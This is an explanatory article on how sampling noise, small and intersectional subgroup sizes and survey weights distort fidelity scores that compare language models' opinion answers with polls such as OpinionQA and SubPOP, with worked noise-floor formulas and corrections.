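# Noisy survey ground truth in judging how faithfully AI models represent small and intersectional groups

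## How models are scored against survey groups

In survey-based evaluation, researchers ask a language model opinion-poll questions and measure how closely its answers match those of a human population or a group within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. The reference survey is the poll that supplies the human answers. A fidelity score is any number that measures how closely the model's answers match them.

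Some researchers compare models with survey groups to find out whose opinions a model reflects. People ask chatbots about gun laws, religion and marriage, where no answer is correct, and the chatbots' answers are closer to some people's views than to others'. Other researchers want to know whether a model can stand in for survey respondents. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes a growing number of studies that use models this way, to pilot research and to simulate many interacting people. Members of a poorly matched group may only find a chatbot's opinions foreign, but a researcher who replaces that group with a model may publish false statements about people who were never surveyed.

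Researchers compare a model's answers with survey figures for a human group, and those figures are estimates. A poll reaches only some of a group's members, and for a small group that can be a few dozen people. Part of any mismatch between model and group therefore comes from the poll.

### OpinionQA and its score

Several later studies take their scoring from OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to privacy to family life. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built it for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) from 15 polls that Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of about 10,000 people. Each poll had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Polls suit this kind of scoring because experts have already chosen the topics and tested the wording, the fixed answer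 options fit easily into a prompt, and Pew records each respondent's demographic details.

That last item allows a comparison with 60 demographic groups, each defined by one of twelve attributes: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, religious attendance, party, income and ideology. OpinionQA has separate groups for women, Black respondents and people aged 65 and over, but no intersectional subgroups (those that combine two or more attributes), such as Black women over 65.

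For each question and each group, Santurkar and colleagues calculate the share of the group behind each option. They weight each respondent's answer using survey weights from Pew, which correct for kinds of people the sample contains too many or too few of. For the model, they put the question in a prompt and record the probability it assigns to each answer letter as the next piece of text. They drop the "Refused" option and rescale the rest to add up to one. They then measure how far apart the two distributions over the same options are.

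The scores use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution of answers into the other. The options are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so "a great deal" is one step from "a fair amount" and three steps from "not at all". A middle option listed last, such as "neither", gets the average of the other numbers. If every human answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all", a cruder measure that ignores the order and only counts disagreements would rate the two models as equally wrong.

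A small case by hand, with invented numbers for a question with four options:

| Answer | Group | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A great deal | 40% | 20% |
| 2. A fair amount | 30% | 30% |
| 3. Not too much | 20% | 30% |
| 4. Not at all | 10% | 20% |

Turning the group's distribution into the model's requires moving 20 percentage points out of option 1. Ten move two steps to option 3, and ten move three steps to option 4. The distance is 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.5.

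With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, which here is 3. The score for one question is

1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

or 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83 in the example. The group's fidelity score is the average of this number over all the questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match on every question, and 0 means that model and group sit at opposite ends of every scale. Note that 0.83 sounds better than it is, since the model in the example gives "not at all" twice as often as the group does. The scores need a human yardstick, and Santurkar and colleagues supply one by scoring human groups against each other.

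### Findings of the 2023 study

The study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, the largest with 178 billion parameters. All date from the GPT-3 era and are now several generations old. All 60 human groups matched the US public better than any model did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback tended to do worse than those without such tuning. One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, a level of agreement no real group of people shows on a contested question.

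All nine models represented some groups poorly. Santurkar and colleagues name people aged 65 and over, Mormons, widowed people and, elsewhere in the paper, people who often attend religious services. They give a plausible explanation for the age result. OpenAI had published the demographics of the workers who rated answers for an earlier model, and almost none of them were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of each of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group, but the disparities between groups remained.

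The list of groups no longer describes current models. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) notes that the hardest groups differ from study to study. The 2023 work singled out older Americans, while another study counted Generation Z among the identity groups that models most often misportrayed. In the 2026 paper's own test of three models on a vaccine question, all three were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats.

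Models still fit survey populations poorly overall. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) ran six models on eight issues, with 640 simulated people each, and found that every model was 23 to 31 percentage points from the population on an average question. GPT-6-sol, at 31, was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1-mini, at 30. The paper also checked whether each model got the direction of the difference right for 110 pairs of demographic groups. No model was right on more than 51 pairs. Where two human groups differ by only a point or two, the poll itself may have the direction wrong, so some of those misses may reflect errors in the poll rather than in the models. But sampling error in a reasonably large survey can hardly explain a 30-point gap for a whole population.

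The method has also stayed in use longer than the models it was first used to test. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports Wasserstein distances for each group in OpinionQA before and after training on survey answers, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies the 2023 score to public opinion in Asia. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) defines the "ground truth" distribution as the weighted share of a subgroup that chose each answer.

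### What the score leaves out

"Ground truth" is a fair name for the answers of several thousand people, but too strong for the answers of forty. The OpinionQA formula treats the two groups alike, because it takes the survey shares as known and has no term for the number of respondents. Santurkar and colleagues did check for noise on the model's side. They repeated the analysis with other prompt formats and with the answer options in shuffled order, and the ranking of models and the broad pattern across groups held up. They also warn that question wording and respondents' wish to give acceptable answers may distort the human figures, but they give no standard errors for the groups' answers.

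It helps to keep four quantities apart:

- **p**, the population distribution: the shares that would result if every member of the group answered the question. Nobody observes it.
- **p̂** ("p-hat"), the survey estimate of p. When it comes only from the group's own respondents, statisticians call it a direct estimate.
- **q**, the model's distribution over the same answers.
- **The score**, which the researcher computes from q and p̂.

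The score is meant to show how far q lies from p, but it measures the distance from q to the survey estimate p̂. This estimate differs from p because the pollster asked only some people, and the difference is called sampling error. Even a model with q exactly equal to p would therefore usually score below 1. The average distance between such a model and the survey is the noise floor.

How large is the sampling error? Take one answer option, let p now stand for the share of the group that would choose it, and suppose the pollster draws n members of the group at random. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

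√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.6 percentage points for n = 1,000, 7.1 points for n = 50 and 11.2 points for n = 20. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many people. Pollsters usually report a margin of error of about two standard errors, and the true value falls within that margin in roughly 95 samples out of 100. A survey figure of 50% is therefore compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to 64% if there are 50 respondents, and from 28% to 72% if there are 20.

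These margins are best cases because the formula assumes a simple random sample. Real polls have somewhat larger margins, mostly because of their weights. Pew Research Center's *Sample sizes and margins of sampling error* (2025) covers the 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study, which surveyed 36,908 US adults, far more than an ordinary poll. The sample contained 366 Black Republicans (including people who lean Republican). The formula gives a margin of 5.1 points for this group, while Pew reports 6.6.

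The same survey shows roughly how well a poll can measure the three groups the 2023 study singled out. Pew Research Center (2025) lists their sizes and margins. The last two columns below scale those sizes down to a poll of 2,524 people, the smallest in OpinionQA, and apply the simple formula.

| Group | Respondents out of 36,908 | Pew's margin of error | Expected out of 2,524 | Standard error at 50% |
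| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 65 and over | 13,289 | ±1.2 points | 909 | 1.7 points |
| Widowed | 3,190 | ±2.6 points | 218 | 3.4 points |
| Latter-day Saints (Mormons) | 565 | ±6.2 points | 39 | 8.0 points |

The American Trends Panel surely has a somewhat different make-up, so the scaled numbers are rough, but their order is hardly in doubt. The claim about older people rests on solid survey data, but the data on Mormons are much weaker. On a single question in a small poll, a ten-point gap between a model and the Mormon respondents could easily be sampling error. Averaging over many questions evens out errors that happen to raise or lower the model's score, but it does not remove the noise floor. That floor is higher for smaller groups, so a ranking of groups by score partly reflects their size.

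### How a sample of 5,000 divides

The groups discussed so far share a single attribute. Combining attributes quickly makes groups smaller. A cell is the set of survey respondents who share one category or combination of categories, and population counts show how many people to expect in each.

NCES's *Number of persons age 18 and over*, a table from the US government's education statistics agency, gives such counts for 2021. It breaks adults down by sex, age and education, and separately by race, age and education. It does not cross race with sex, so the last two rows below assume that women make up the same 55% of older Black adults as they do of all older adults. (The true share is probably a little higher, which would add a few people at most.)

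| Group | Expected respondents out of 5,000 | Standard error at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 5,000 | 0.7 points |
| Women | 2,576 | 1.0 points |
| Women aged 65 and over | 604 | 2.0 points |
| Black women aged 65 and over | about 57 | 6.6 points |
| Black women aged 65 and over with at least a bachelor's degree | about 13 | 13.9 points |

A national poll of 5,000 is a large one by ordinary standards, and three further cuts after sex leave 13 people.

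Multiplying the separate population shares overestimates the number of older Black respondents. Black Americans make up 12% of adults and people over 65 make up 22%, which would give 132. The actual counts imply 103, because the Black population is younger. Pew Research Center puts its median age in 2024 at 33.7 years, against 40.2 for other Americans. More recent population figures also give 103. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States*, 18.0% of all residents in 2024 were 65 or older and 21.5% were children, so older people were about 23% of adults. Bowling Green State University's *Demographic Variation by Age Among U.S. Adults Aged 50+, 2024* gives the Black share of that age group as 9%.

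OpinionQA's own categories for sex, age, race and education would produce 2 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 240 cells. If 5,000 respondents were spread evenly, each cell would have about 21, giving a standard error of 11 points. The actual spread would be uneven: based on NCES counts, the sample would include about 261 White people over 65 whose education ended with high school, men and women together, and 4 Asian people over 65 with an associate's degree. For some combinations, such as Black adults in their late twenties with a doctorate, NCES publishes no number because the government survey behind its table has too few cases for a reliable one. Adding geography makes the cells smaller still. *Introduction to MRP*, a tutorial on estimating opinion in small groups, crosses 50 states with six age groups, two sexes, four ethnic groups and five levels of education, which makes 12,000 cells. The tutorial's survey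 has fewer respondents than that, so some cells must be empty.

Some recent evaluations guard against groups with too few respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) prompts the models for only about 100 respondents per survey item, but computes the human distributions from the full survey. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) leaves out any category with fewer than 100 respondents. In the sample of 5,000, that cutoff would barely include older Black adults, with 103 respondents, and would exclude older Black women. The cutoff keeps the noisiest comparisons out of the results, but it also leaves out the groups for which a model's errors are hardest to see.

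## Why a perfect model would still score below perfect

Requiring at least 100 respondents lowers the noise floor but does not remove it. The floor depends on the number of respondents, how divided the group is and which distance measure the researcher uses. For the common measures, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate it.

### The floor for one answer option

Take a single answer option, and let p, p̂ and q be its shares in the group, the survey and the model's answers. The measured gap combines the model's true error with the poll's sampling error:

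q − p̂ = (q − p) − (p̂ − p)

Now square both sides and average over all the samples the pollster might have drawn. The product of the two errors drops out, because the errors of a random sample average to zero. What remains is

average of (q − p̂)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The last term is the sampling variance, which is the square of the standard error and does not depend on the model. For a question with several options, the expected total is the true squared error plus the sum of the sampling variances. Suppose half of a group agrees with a statement and a model puts the share at 60%. In squared percentage points, the expected squared error is 100 + 2.5 against a poll of 1,000 people and 100 + 50 against a poll of 50. With 50 respondents, a third of the expected error comes from the poll.

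Most fidelity scores use absolute gaps instead of squared ones. For a perfect model, the gap is entirely sampling error, and the average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) (about 0.8) times its standard error. If the group is evenly split, a perfect model misses the survey figure by an average of 1.3 percentage points at n = 1,000, 5.6 points at n = 50 and 8.9 points at n = 20. Survey weights usually raise these figures.

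The floor is lower when a group mostly agrees. With 50 respondents and a 90–10 split, it is 3.4 points. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo's distance from human answers grew as the humans became more divided. This is probably mainly because the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, but a perfect model would show a weaker version of the same trend because of this floor.

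### The floor for a whole question

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compute the Wasserstein distance by adding up the absolute gaps between two sets of cumulative shares, meaning the share of people who chose option 1, then option 1 or 2, and so on. Each cumulative share is a proportion, so it adds about 0.8 of its standard error to the floor.

The four-option example from the previous section had a group split 40–30–20–10, with cumulative shares of 40%, 70% and 90%. With 50 respondents their standard errors are 6.9, 6.5 and 4.2 points, which add up to 17.7. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a distance of 0.14, and dividing by the largest possible distance, 3, gives 0.047. A model that answers exactly 40–30–20–10 would do this well on average:

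| Respondents | Noise floor (0-to-1 scale) | Average score of a perfect model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.047 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.074 | 0.93 |

These differences look small, but so do the differences between models and groups on this scale, where the clearly wrong model in that example scored 0.83.

Some researchers prefer total variation distance, the share of people who would have to change their answers for two distributions to match. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, use it to test eight models against groups with one, two or three attributes in 15 Pew polls, down to groups of 20. Their formula for the floor follows the same logic:

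average distance ≈ ½ · √(2/(πn)) · Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

where the sum runs over the answer options. On an evenly divided four-option question a perfect model would score about 0.15 against 20 respondents and 0.07 against 100. In simulations with known distributions, the formula stayed within 4% of the exact value for samples as small as 20, and where it erred it put the floor slightly too high.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is a less intuitive measure that researchers often use to train models. It adds up, over the options, the survey share times the logarithm of the survey share divided by the model's share:

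KL(p̂ ‖ q) = Σ p̂ᵢ ln(p̂ᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two distributions are equal. When they are close, it is approximately half the sum of (p̂ᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ. For a perfect model, the average of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so each option contributes (1 − pᵢ)/n. With K options these contributions sum to (K − 1)/n, and half of that is the floor:

(K − 1) / (2n)

With five options, the floor is 0.1 for 20 respondents and 0.002 for 1,000. Unlike the other floors, it does not depend on how divided the group is, at least when a fair number of respondents choose each option. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) gives the same expression for the lowest worst-case average loss that any estimate of p from a large sample can achieve, where the loss is the KL divergence with the true distribution as its first argument.

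The order of the two distributions matters. If the survey shares come second, in the denominator, the divergence is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to an option that no respondent chose. If 5% of a group favours an option, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 respondents will choose it. *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) notes that the expected loss of raw sample shares is generally infinite for this reason. Anyone who puts the survey shares second has to first give some probability to the options nobody chose.

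The quantity (K − 1)/(2n) also affects comparisons of how varied opinions are within a group. The usual measure is entropy, which is highest when answers spread evenly over the options. A small sample understates entropy by about (K − 1)/(2n) on average, so a small group looks more unanimous than it is. Rennard and Xypolopoulos correct for this and still find that simulated groups are more varied than real ones, by 0.18 to 0.23. With five options and 20 respondents, the uncorrected difference would be about 0.1 larger.

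### Why more questions do not help

Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel the noise, because a distance is never negative. If a poll comes out too high on one question and too low on the next, both errors add to a perfect model's distance from the poll.

Suppose a perfect model answers 500 yes/no questions about a group that is evenly split on each one, and the survey sampled 50 of the group's members. The measured gap on a single question averages 5.6 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the errors on different questions are independent, the 95% interval for the average gap runs from about 5.3 to 6.0 points with 500 questions, and from 5.5 to 5.8 with 5,000. Adding questions narrows the interval around the noise floor, so it excludes zero, the correct answer, more firmly. A researcher who took the interval at face value would report a highly significant misrepresentation by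 a model that has no error.

The errors are not independent, because the same people answer many of the questions. If the 50 respondents are unusually religious, the survey results for every question about religion will have related errors. The true interval is therefore wider than the one calculated here, but the floor is unchanged.

### The floors in SubPOP

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* gives the most detailed published floors for Pew's groups. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP for the paper. They trained four open models on 3,229 Pew questions with the answer distributions of 22 groups, then tested them on 500 contentious OpinionQA questions and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, a US survey run by a different organisation.

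Suh and colleagues estimate the floor with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new sample by redrawing respondents from the existing one. For a group with n respondents across all polls, they draw n of them at random with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. Each person keeps their survey weight and all their answers, which preserves the links between questions. The researchers then recompute the group's distribution on each question, measure its Wasserstein distance from the original distribution, and average over the questions. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the mean with a 95% interval.

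The average floor across the 22 groups is 0.031 on OpinionQA and 0.033 on the General Social Survey. A guess that gives every option equal probability scores 0.178 on OpinionQA. The best result from prompting alone was 0.138, and after training the four models scored between 0.094 and 0.106. Suh and colleagues estimate from the trend in their data that 25 times as much training data would bring one of the models to 0.07. The models' average error is still much larger than the noise, so they have room to improve.

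The floor varies widely across the 23 groups that the models did not see in training, from 0.013 for people aged 65 and over to 0.083 for Orthodox Christians. If these distances are on the 0-to-1 scale, as their size suggests, a simple random sample of about 16 people would produce the Orthodox floor on the 40–30–20–10 question, and a sample of about 650 would produce the floor for older people.

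After training, Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the four models, did worst on the four groups, out of 23, with the highest floors: Orthodox Christians, Buddhists, people of "other" race and people of "other" religion. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of this match would be 1 in 8,855. Similarly, among the groups seen in training, Muslims, Hindus and Jews have both the highest floors (0.089, 0.079 and 0.058) and the largest distances after training.

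That could mean the models are accurate but the survey data are noisy. It could also mean the models really are worse on small groups, possibly because their training data included less text about them. Suh and colleagues suspect a third reason for the "other" race category, whose members have such different backgrounds that the answers of larger racial groups don't help much in predicting theirs. Separating these explanations requires removing the noise from the distances.

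### Taking the floor out again

Subtracting the floor from the measured distance gives the right answer for a perfect model but a badly wrong one for most others. Sampling error adds its full amount to the distance only when the model has no true error for it to cancel. If a model is off by 20 points and the poll has a standard error of 7, sampling error widens the measured gap about as often as it narrows it, so it hardly changes the average.

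The exact relation comes from what statisticians call the folded normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with its negative half flipped over to the positive side. With a true error d and a standard error s, the average measured gap is

s · √(2/π) · exp(−d²/2s²) + d · (1 − 2Φ(−d/s))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At d = 0 the formula gives the noise floor, and for large d it gives d itself. The table applies it to an evenly split group of 50, with a floor of 5.6 points, and compares simple subtraction with subtraction in squares, which means taking the square root of the squared gap minus the squared floor. All figures are in percentage points.

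| True error | Average measured gap | After subtracting the floor | After subtracting in squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 14.4 | 19.2 |

Simple subtraction removes half of a true ten-point error. Subtracting in squares also removes too much, but far less. Researchers who can return to the individual questions can correct exactly by scoring in squared distances from the start and subtracting the estimated sampling variance, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), for each answer option before averaging. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use simple subtraction for most of their error figures and say that it over-corrects. For an analysis in which leftover noise could have created the result, they subtract in squares instead.

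Applied to the SubPOP groups, the two corrections disagree about which one fares worst:

| Group | Noise floor | Distance after training | After subtracting the floor | After subtracting in squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthodox | 0.083 | 0.180 | 0.097 | 0.160 |
| Buddhist | 0.063 | 0.149 | 0.086 | 0.135 |
| Other race | 0.050 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.135 |
| Other religion | 0.051 | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.112 |
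| Aged 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.114 |

Simple subtraction puts older people at the top of the list, ahead of Orthodox Christians. Subtracting squares instead keeps Orthodox Christians worst by a clear margin, and only "other religion" drops a place. This method is much closer to the truth if the model's errors are of similar size on all questions. If the model is nearly right on many questions and far off on a few, the adjusted figures can be somewhat too high.

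Averaged over possible samples, however, the measured distance is never smaller than the true one and never larger than the true one plus the floor. The true distance should therefore lie between about 0.097 and 0.180 for Orthodox Christians and between 0.102 and 0.115 for older people. These ranges overlap, but the true distance for Orthodox Christians could be near the bottom of its range only if the model were almost exactly right on most questions and very wrong on the rest, which is hard to believe. Noise explains part of their poor result, but probably a fairly small part.

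The choice of correction also affects how much the training appears to help. Suh and colleagues report a "relative improvement", the share of the gap between the untrained model and the floor that training closed, and they measure the gap by simple subtraction. For Orthodox Christians the improvement is 30%, but subtracting the floor in squares would make it 22%. For older people, where the floor is low, the figures are 44% and 41%. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of whether models can produce random numbers with a given distribution, also subtracts an average noise distance from the Wasserstein distance. Simple subtraction is a good way to check whether a model differs from the target at all, but it understates the size of the difference.

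### Bootstrap floors and split halves

Other researchers estimate the noise by splitting the respondents at random into two halves and measuring the distance between them. This method is simple and automatically includes the effect of weights, but the average distance it gives is twice the noise floor. Each half has n/2 people, so its sampling variance is twice that of the full sample. The variance of the difference between two independent halves is the sum of their variances, or four times that of the full sample, so the standard error is twice as large. A bootstrap sample avoids this doubling because it has the full n people, so it differs from the original sample by about one standard error, as the original does from the population.

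(For very small groups the bootstrap floor is slightly too low. An option that none of the 15 respondents chose can never turn up in a redraw.)

The factor of two holds in real data. In Pew groups with at least 40 respondents, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found split-half distances 1.01 to 1.02 times as large as the theory predicts. The average distance was 0.079 for groups defined by one attribute, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. GPT-4o-mini's errors were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269, or 1.8 to 2.7 times the split-half distances. A perfect model's error would be about half the split-half distance, so GPT-4o-mini's error is roughly four to five times that of a perfect model.

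Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, applied the method to a much smaller dataset of 85 people who had filled in two psychological scales, one on the belief that people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. He simulated these people with 252 combinations of model, settings and prompt. He also split the real respondents in half 2,000 times.

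| Scale | Distance between human halves | 95% of splits | Average distance of simulations from humans | Central 95% of simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

The average simulation is clearly worse than another group of humans. Some of the best simulations fall inside the human range, but that range comes from splitting the 85 respondents into halves of 42 or 43. Compared against all 85, a model with the exact population distribution would average about 0.025 on the first scale and 0.015 on the second. A simulation at 0.04 on the first scale would still have some error of its own, though this would be hard to prove with so few respondents.

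Cummins ran a similar check on the correlation between the two scales, but the benchmark was too noisy to be much use. The correlation in one half of the human sample differed from the correlation in the other half by a median of 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations. The best simulation, which had received no demographic information about the people it was supposed to simulate, came closer than the human half in 89% of the splits.

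*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares simulated respondents with 263 real people, using a score that combines several components. The real answers of 100 of those people scored 0.886 rather than a perfect 1. On the component for answer distributions, a second human sample scored 0.99, while no language model exceeded 0.90. On two components that measure relationships in the data, two real samples of 100 agreed so poorly (0.56 and 0.53) that a language model could score higher than real people. Matching human performance on those two components is therefore weak evidence that a model represents people faithfully.

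The right benchmark for a model depends on the question. If the question is whether the model has any error left, the benchmark is the floor for a perfect model. If it is whether the model could replace a second survey of the same size, the benchmark is the distance between two full samples, which is √2, or about 1.4, times the floor. The distance between two halves of one sample is larger than either benchmark, so using it makes the model look better. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses the gap between two halves of a society's respondents to measure sampling noise. This works for ranking societies by noise, but the gap is about twice the error of the full-sample averages.

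Bootstrap floors can also be wrong. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 bootstrap samples to set a floor, called the "Empirical Best", for SocSci210, a collection of 210 experiments with 2.9 million responses. On experiments that the models had not seen, the floor was 0.125, compared with 0.151 for the best model and 0.203 for a uniform guess. But on new conditions of experiments that a model had partly seen, the model scored 0.063, well below the floor of 0.090. A model that knew the exact population shares would only reach the floor on average, so something other than knowing those shares must explain the lower score.

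The floor may be too high. The collection has about 480 responses for each pairing of condition and question. On a 0-to-1 scale, the floor for n responses is at most about 0.4/√n, which is 0.02 for 480. A floor of 0.09 would correspond to about 20 responses, so the comparisons probably use far fewer answers than the collection's size suggests. The model may also have learned something about this particular sample. In some of the experiments, the same people answered under several conditions, so training on some conditions could teach a model the quirks of the people it is later tested on.

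Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare AI models with noisy brain recordings, so they estimate a "noise ceiling", the best score any model could reach. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) examined four common estimators and found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling in various settings. A ceiling that is too low makes a model look closer to perfect than it is, as does a floor that is too high.

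A bootstrap interval around a model's distance does not solve the problem either. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three models on one question, how important God is in people's lives, for 63 combinations of country, sex, age and education, some with as few as 10 respondents. They redrew the respondents 1,000 times for each combination. The 95% intervals were about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and less than 0.05 wide for those with over 300 people. To choose the worst-represented groups, they ranked them by the lower end of the interval instead of by the distance. This is much better than ranking by distance, because a small group needs a very large distance to qualify. But each redraw adds more sampling noise to the noise already in the survey, which makes the whole interval too high, especially for the smallest groups.

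### Noise from the model's answers

So far the model's distribution has been an exact number. It is exact when a researcher reads the probabilities of the answer letters directly, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Many current models do not reveal these probabilities, so researchers ask the model to answer many times and count the results. The counts then have a sampling error of their own. With m independent answers, the variance of the measured gap becomes

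p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m

For a perfect model, an evenly split group and 50 human respondents, the floor rises from 5.6 points to 6.9 with 100 model answers and to 13.8 with 10. With 10, most of the noise comes from sampling so few model answers, so surveying more people would hardly help.

Studies often collect only a small number of model answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes 30 answers at once. Thirty independent answers would give a floor of 7.3 points even if the human shares were known exactly. The paper itself avoids this counting error by having the model state a percentage for each option. *When Synthetic Users Fail* spreads roughly 100 simulated respondents per question over several groups, so each group has fewer. Two separate runs give an idea of the model's noise. Rennard and Xypolopoulos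 tried a version with about 10 simulated people per group and question, and warn against using those results to judge a model's accuracy.

In their main experiment, Rennard and Xypolopoulos instead asked each model to divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the options. This removes the counting error, but the model may still give a different division when asked again. GPT-4o-mini's distributions for the same group and question differed by 0.119 between runs, about as much as those of two random halves of the human respondents. The average error over all groups and questions changed by less than 0.001 from run to run, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that this randomness explains none of their results. The stable average does not quite show that, because noise can raise every run's average by the same amount, just as a poll's sampling error does over 500 questions. Subtracting the squared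 noise from the squared error, as a rough correction, would lower GPT-4o-mini's error on single-attribute groups from 0.212 to about 0.195, so their conclusion that the model is far from the human answers clearly still holds.

Other set-ups are more stable. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which simulates surveys of security experts, repeated runs of the same model and prompt gave almost identical overall distributions, so random model output did not explain the distance from the human experts. Since noise varies so much between set-ups, it makes sense to repeat some of the runs to measure it.

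Researchers can also resample the model's answers and the survey respondents together. Czolgowski and Iyasele treat the 100 answers they collected from each model as fixed, so their intervals leave out the difference that another 100 answers would make. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of ten models and 50,116 European survey respondents, redraws both the answers and the respondents in each round of the bootstrap. The models' alignment scores shifted noticeably under this procedure, while the differences between groups and the population average stayed stable. With 50,000 respondents, sampling people adds little noise to such results, but with a group of 50 it would add a great deal. A researcher can reduce the model's noise by querying it another thousand times for a few dollars, but can't add respondents to a finished survey.

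## Survey weights and effective sample size

The noise floors above depend on n, the number of group members who answered the poll. This number usually overstates how much we can learn about the group from the poll, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others. The more uneven the weights are, the less precise the result is.

### What the weights correct

Some people are more likely to be selected for a survey than others. The General Social Survey interviews one adult per household, so someone who lives alone is three times as likely to be selected as someone who lives with two other adults. *GSS Sampling Design and Weighting* describes multiplying each person's weight by the number of adults in the home to correct for this. From 2004 to 2018, the survey also stopped pursuing roughly half of the people who had not responded after about ten weeks, so anyone it later interviewed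 from the other half counted about double.

Other people are hard to reach or unwilling to answer. In early waves of the World Values Survey, the samples from China, India and Nigeria had too few rural and illiterate people. According to IHSN's *Interviewer instructions*, these people received larger weights to compensate.

Pew's weights matter most here because OpinionQA and SubPOP both use Pew's polls. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) covers a survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026. Each panel member starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of recruitment. Pew then calibrates the weights, adjusting them until the weighted sample matches population figures for age, race, education, religion, party, the 2024 vote and several other characteristics. Finally, it trims the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

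To get a group's result on one answer option, let xᵢ be 1 if respondent i chose the option and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be that person's weight. The weighted share is

p̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where the sums run over the group's members only. Santurkar and colleagues use this calculation for all 60 of their groups. Doubling every weight in the group leaves p̂ unchanged, so an adjustment that gives all Muslims more influence on the national figure does nothing to the figure for Muslims. Inside a group, only the differences between members' weights matter.

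### One person in a cell of 120

The US statistician Leslie Kish defined the design effect as the variance of a survey estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. He also proposed an approximation for the part that comes from uneven weights:

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / mean weight)²

The fraction in brackets is the coefficient of variation of the weights. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample with the same precision. It also equals (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², which is easier to compute.

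In an invented cell of 120 respondents, 114 have a weight of 1, five have a weight of 6 and one has a weight of 16. The weights add up to 160 and their squares to 550, so the effective sample size is 160²/550, or about 47. The design effect is 2.6. For an evenly split question, weighting raises the standard error from 4.6 points to 7.3 and the noise floor from 3.6 points to 5.9.

The person with a weight of 16 holds a tenth of the total. Suppose 57 of the 114 people and three of the five agree with a statement. The weighted result is 57% if the most heavily weighted respondent also agrees and 47% if not. One person's answer can therefore turn a majority into a minority and change a model's apparent error by ten points.

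Weights can be even more uneven than this. *World Values Survey 2010-2014, Wave 6* (Inglehart, Haerpfer and colleagues, 2021) lists weights from 0.05 to 22 for 89,565 respondents. Before scoring a model against a small cell, it is worth checking what share of the cell's total weight comes from the most heavily weighted respondent.

### Design effects in current surveys

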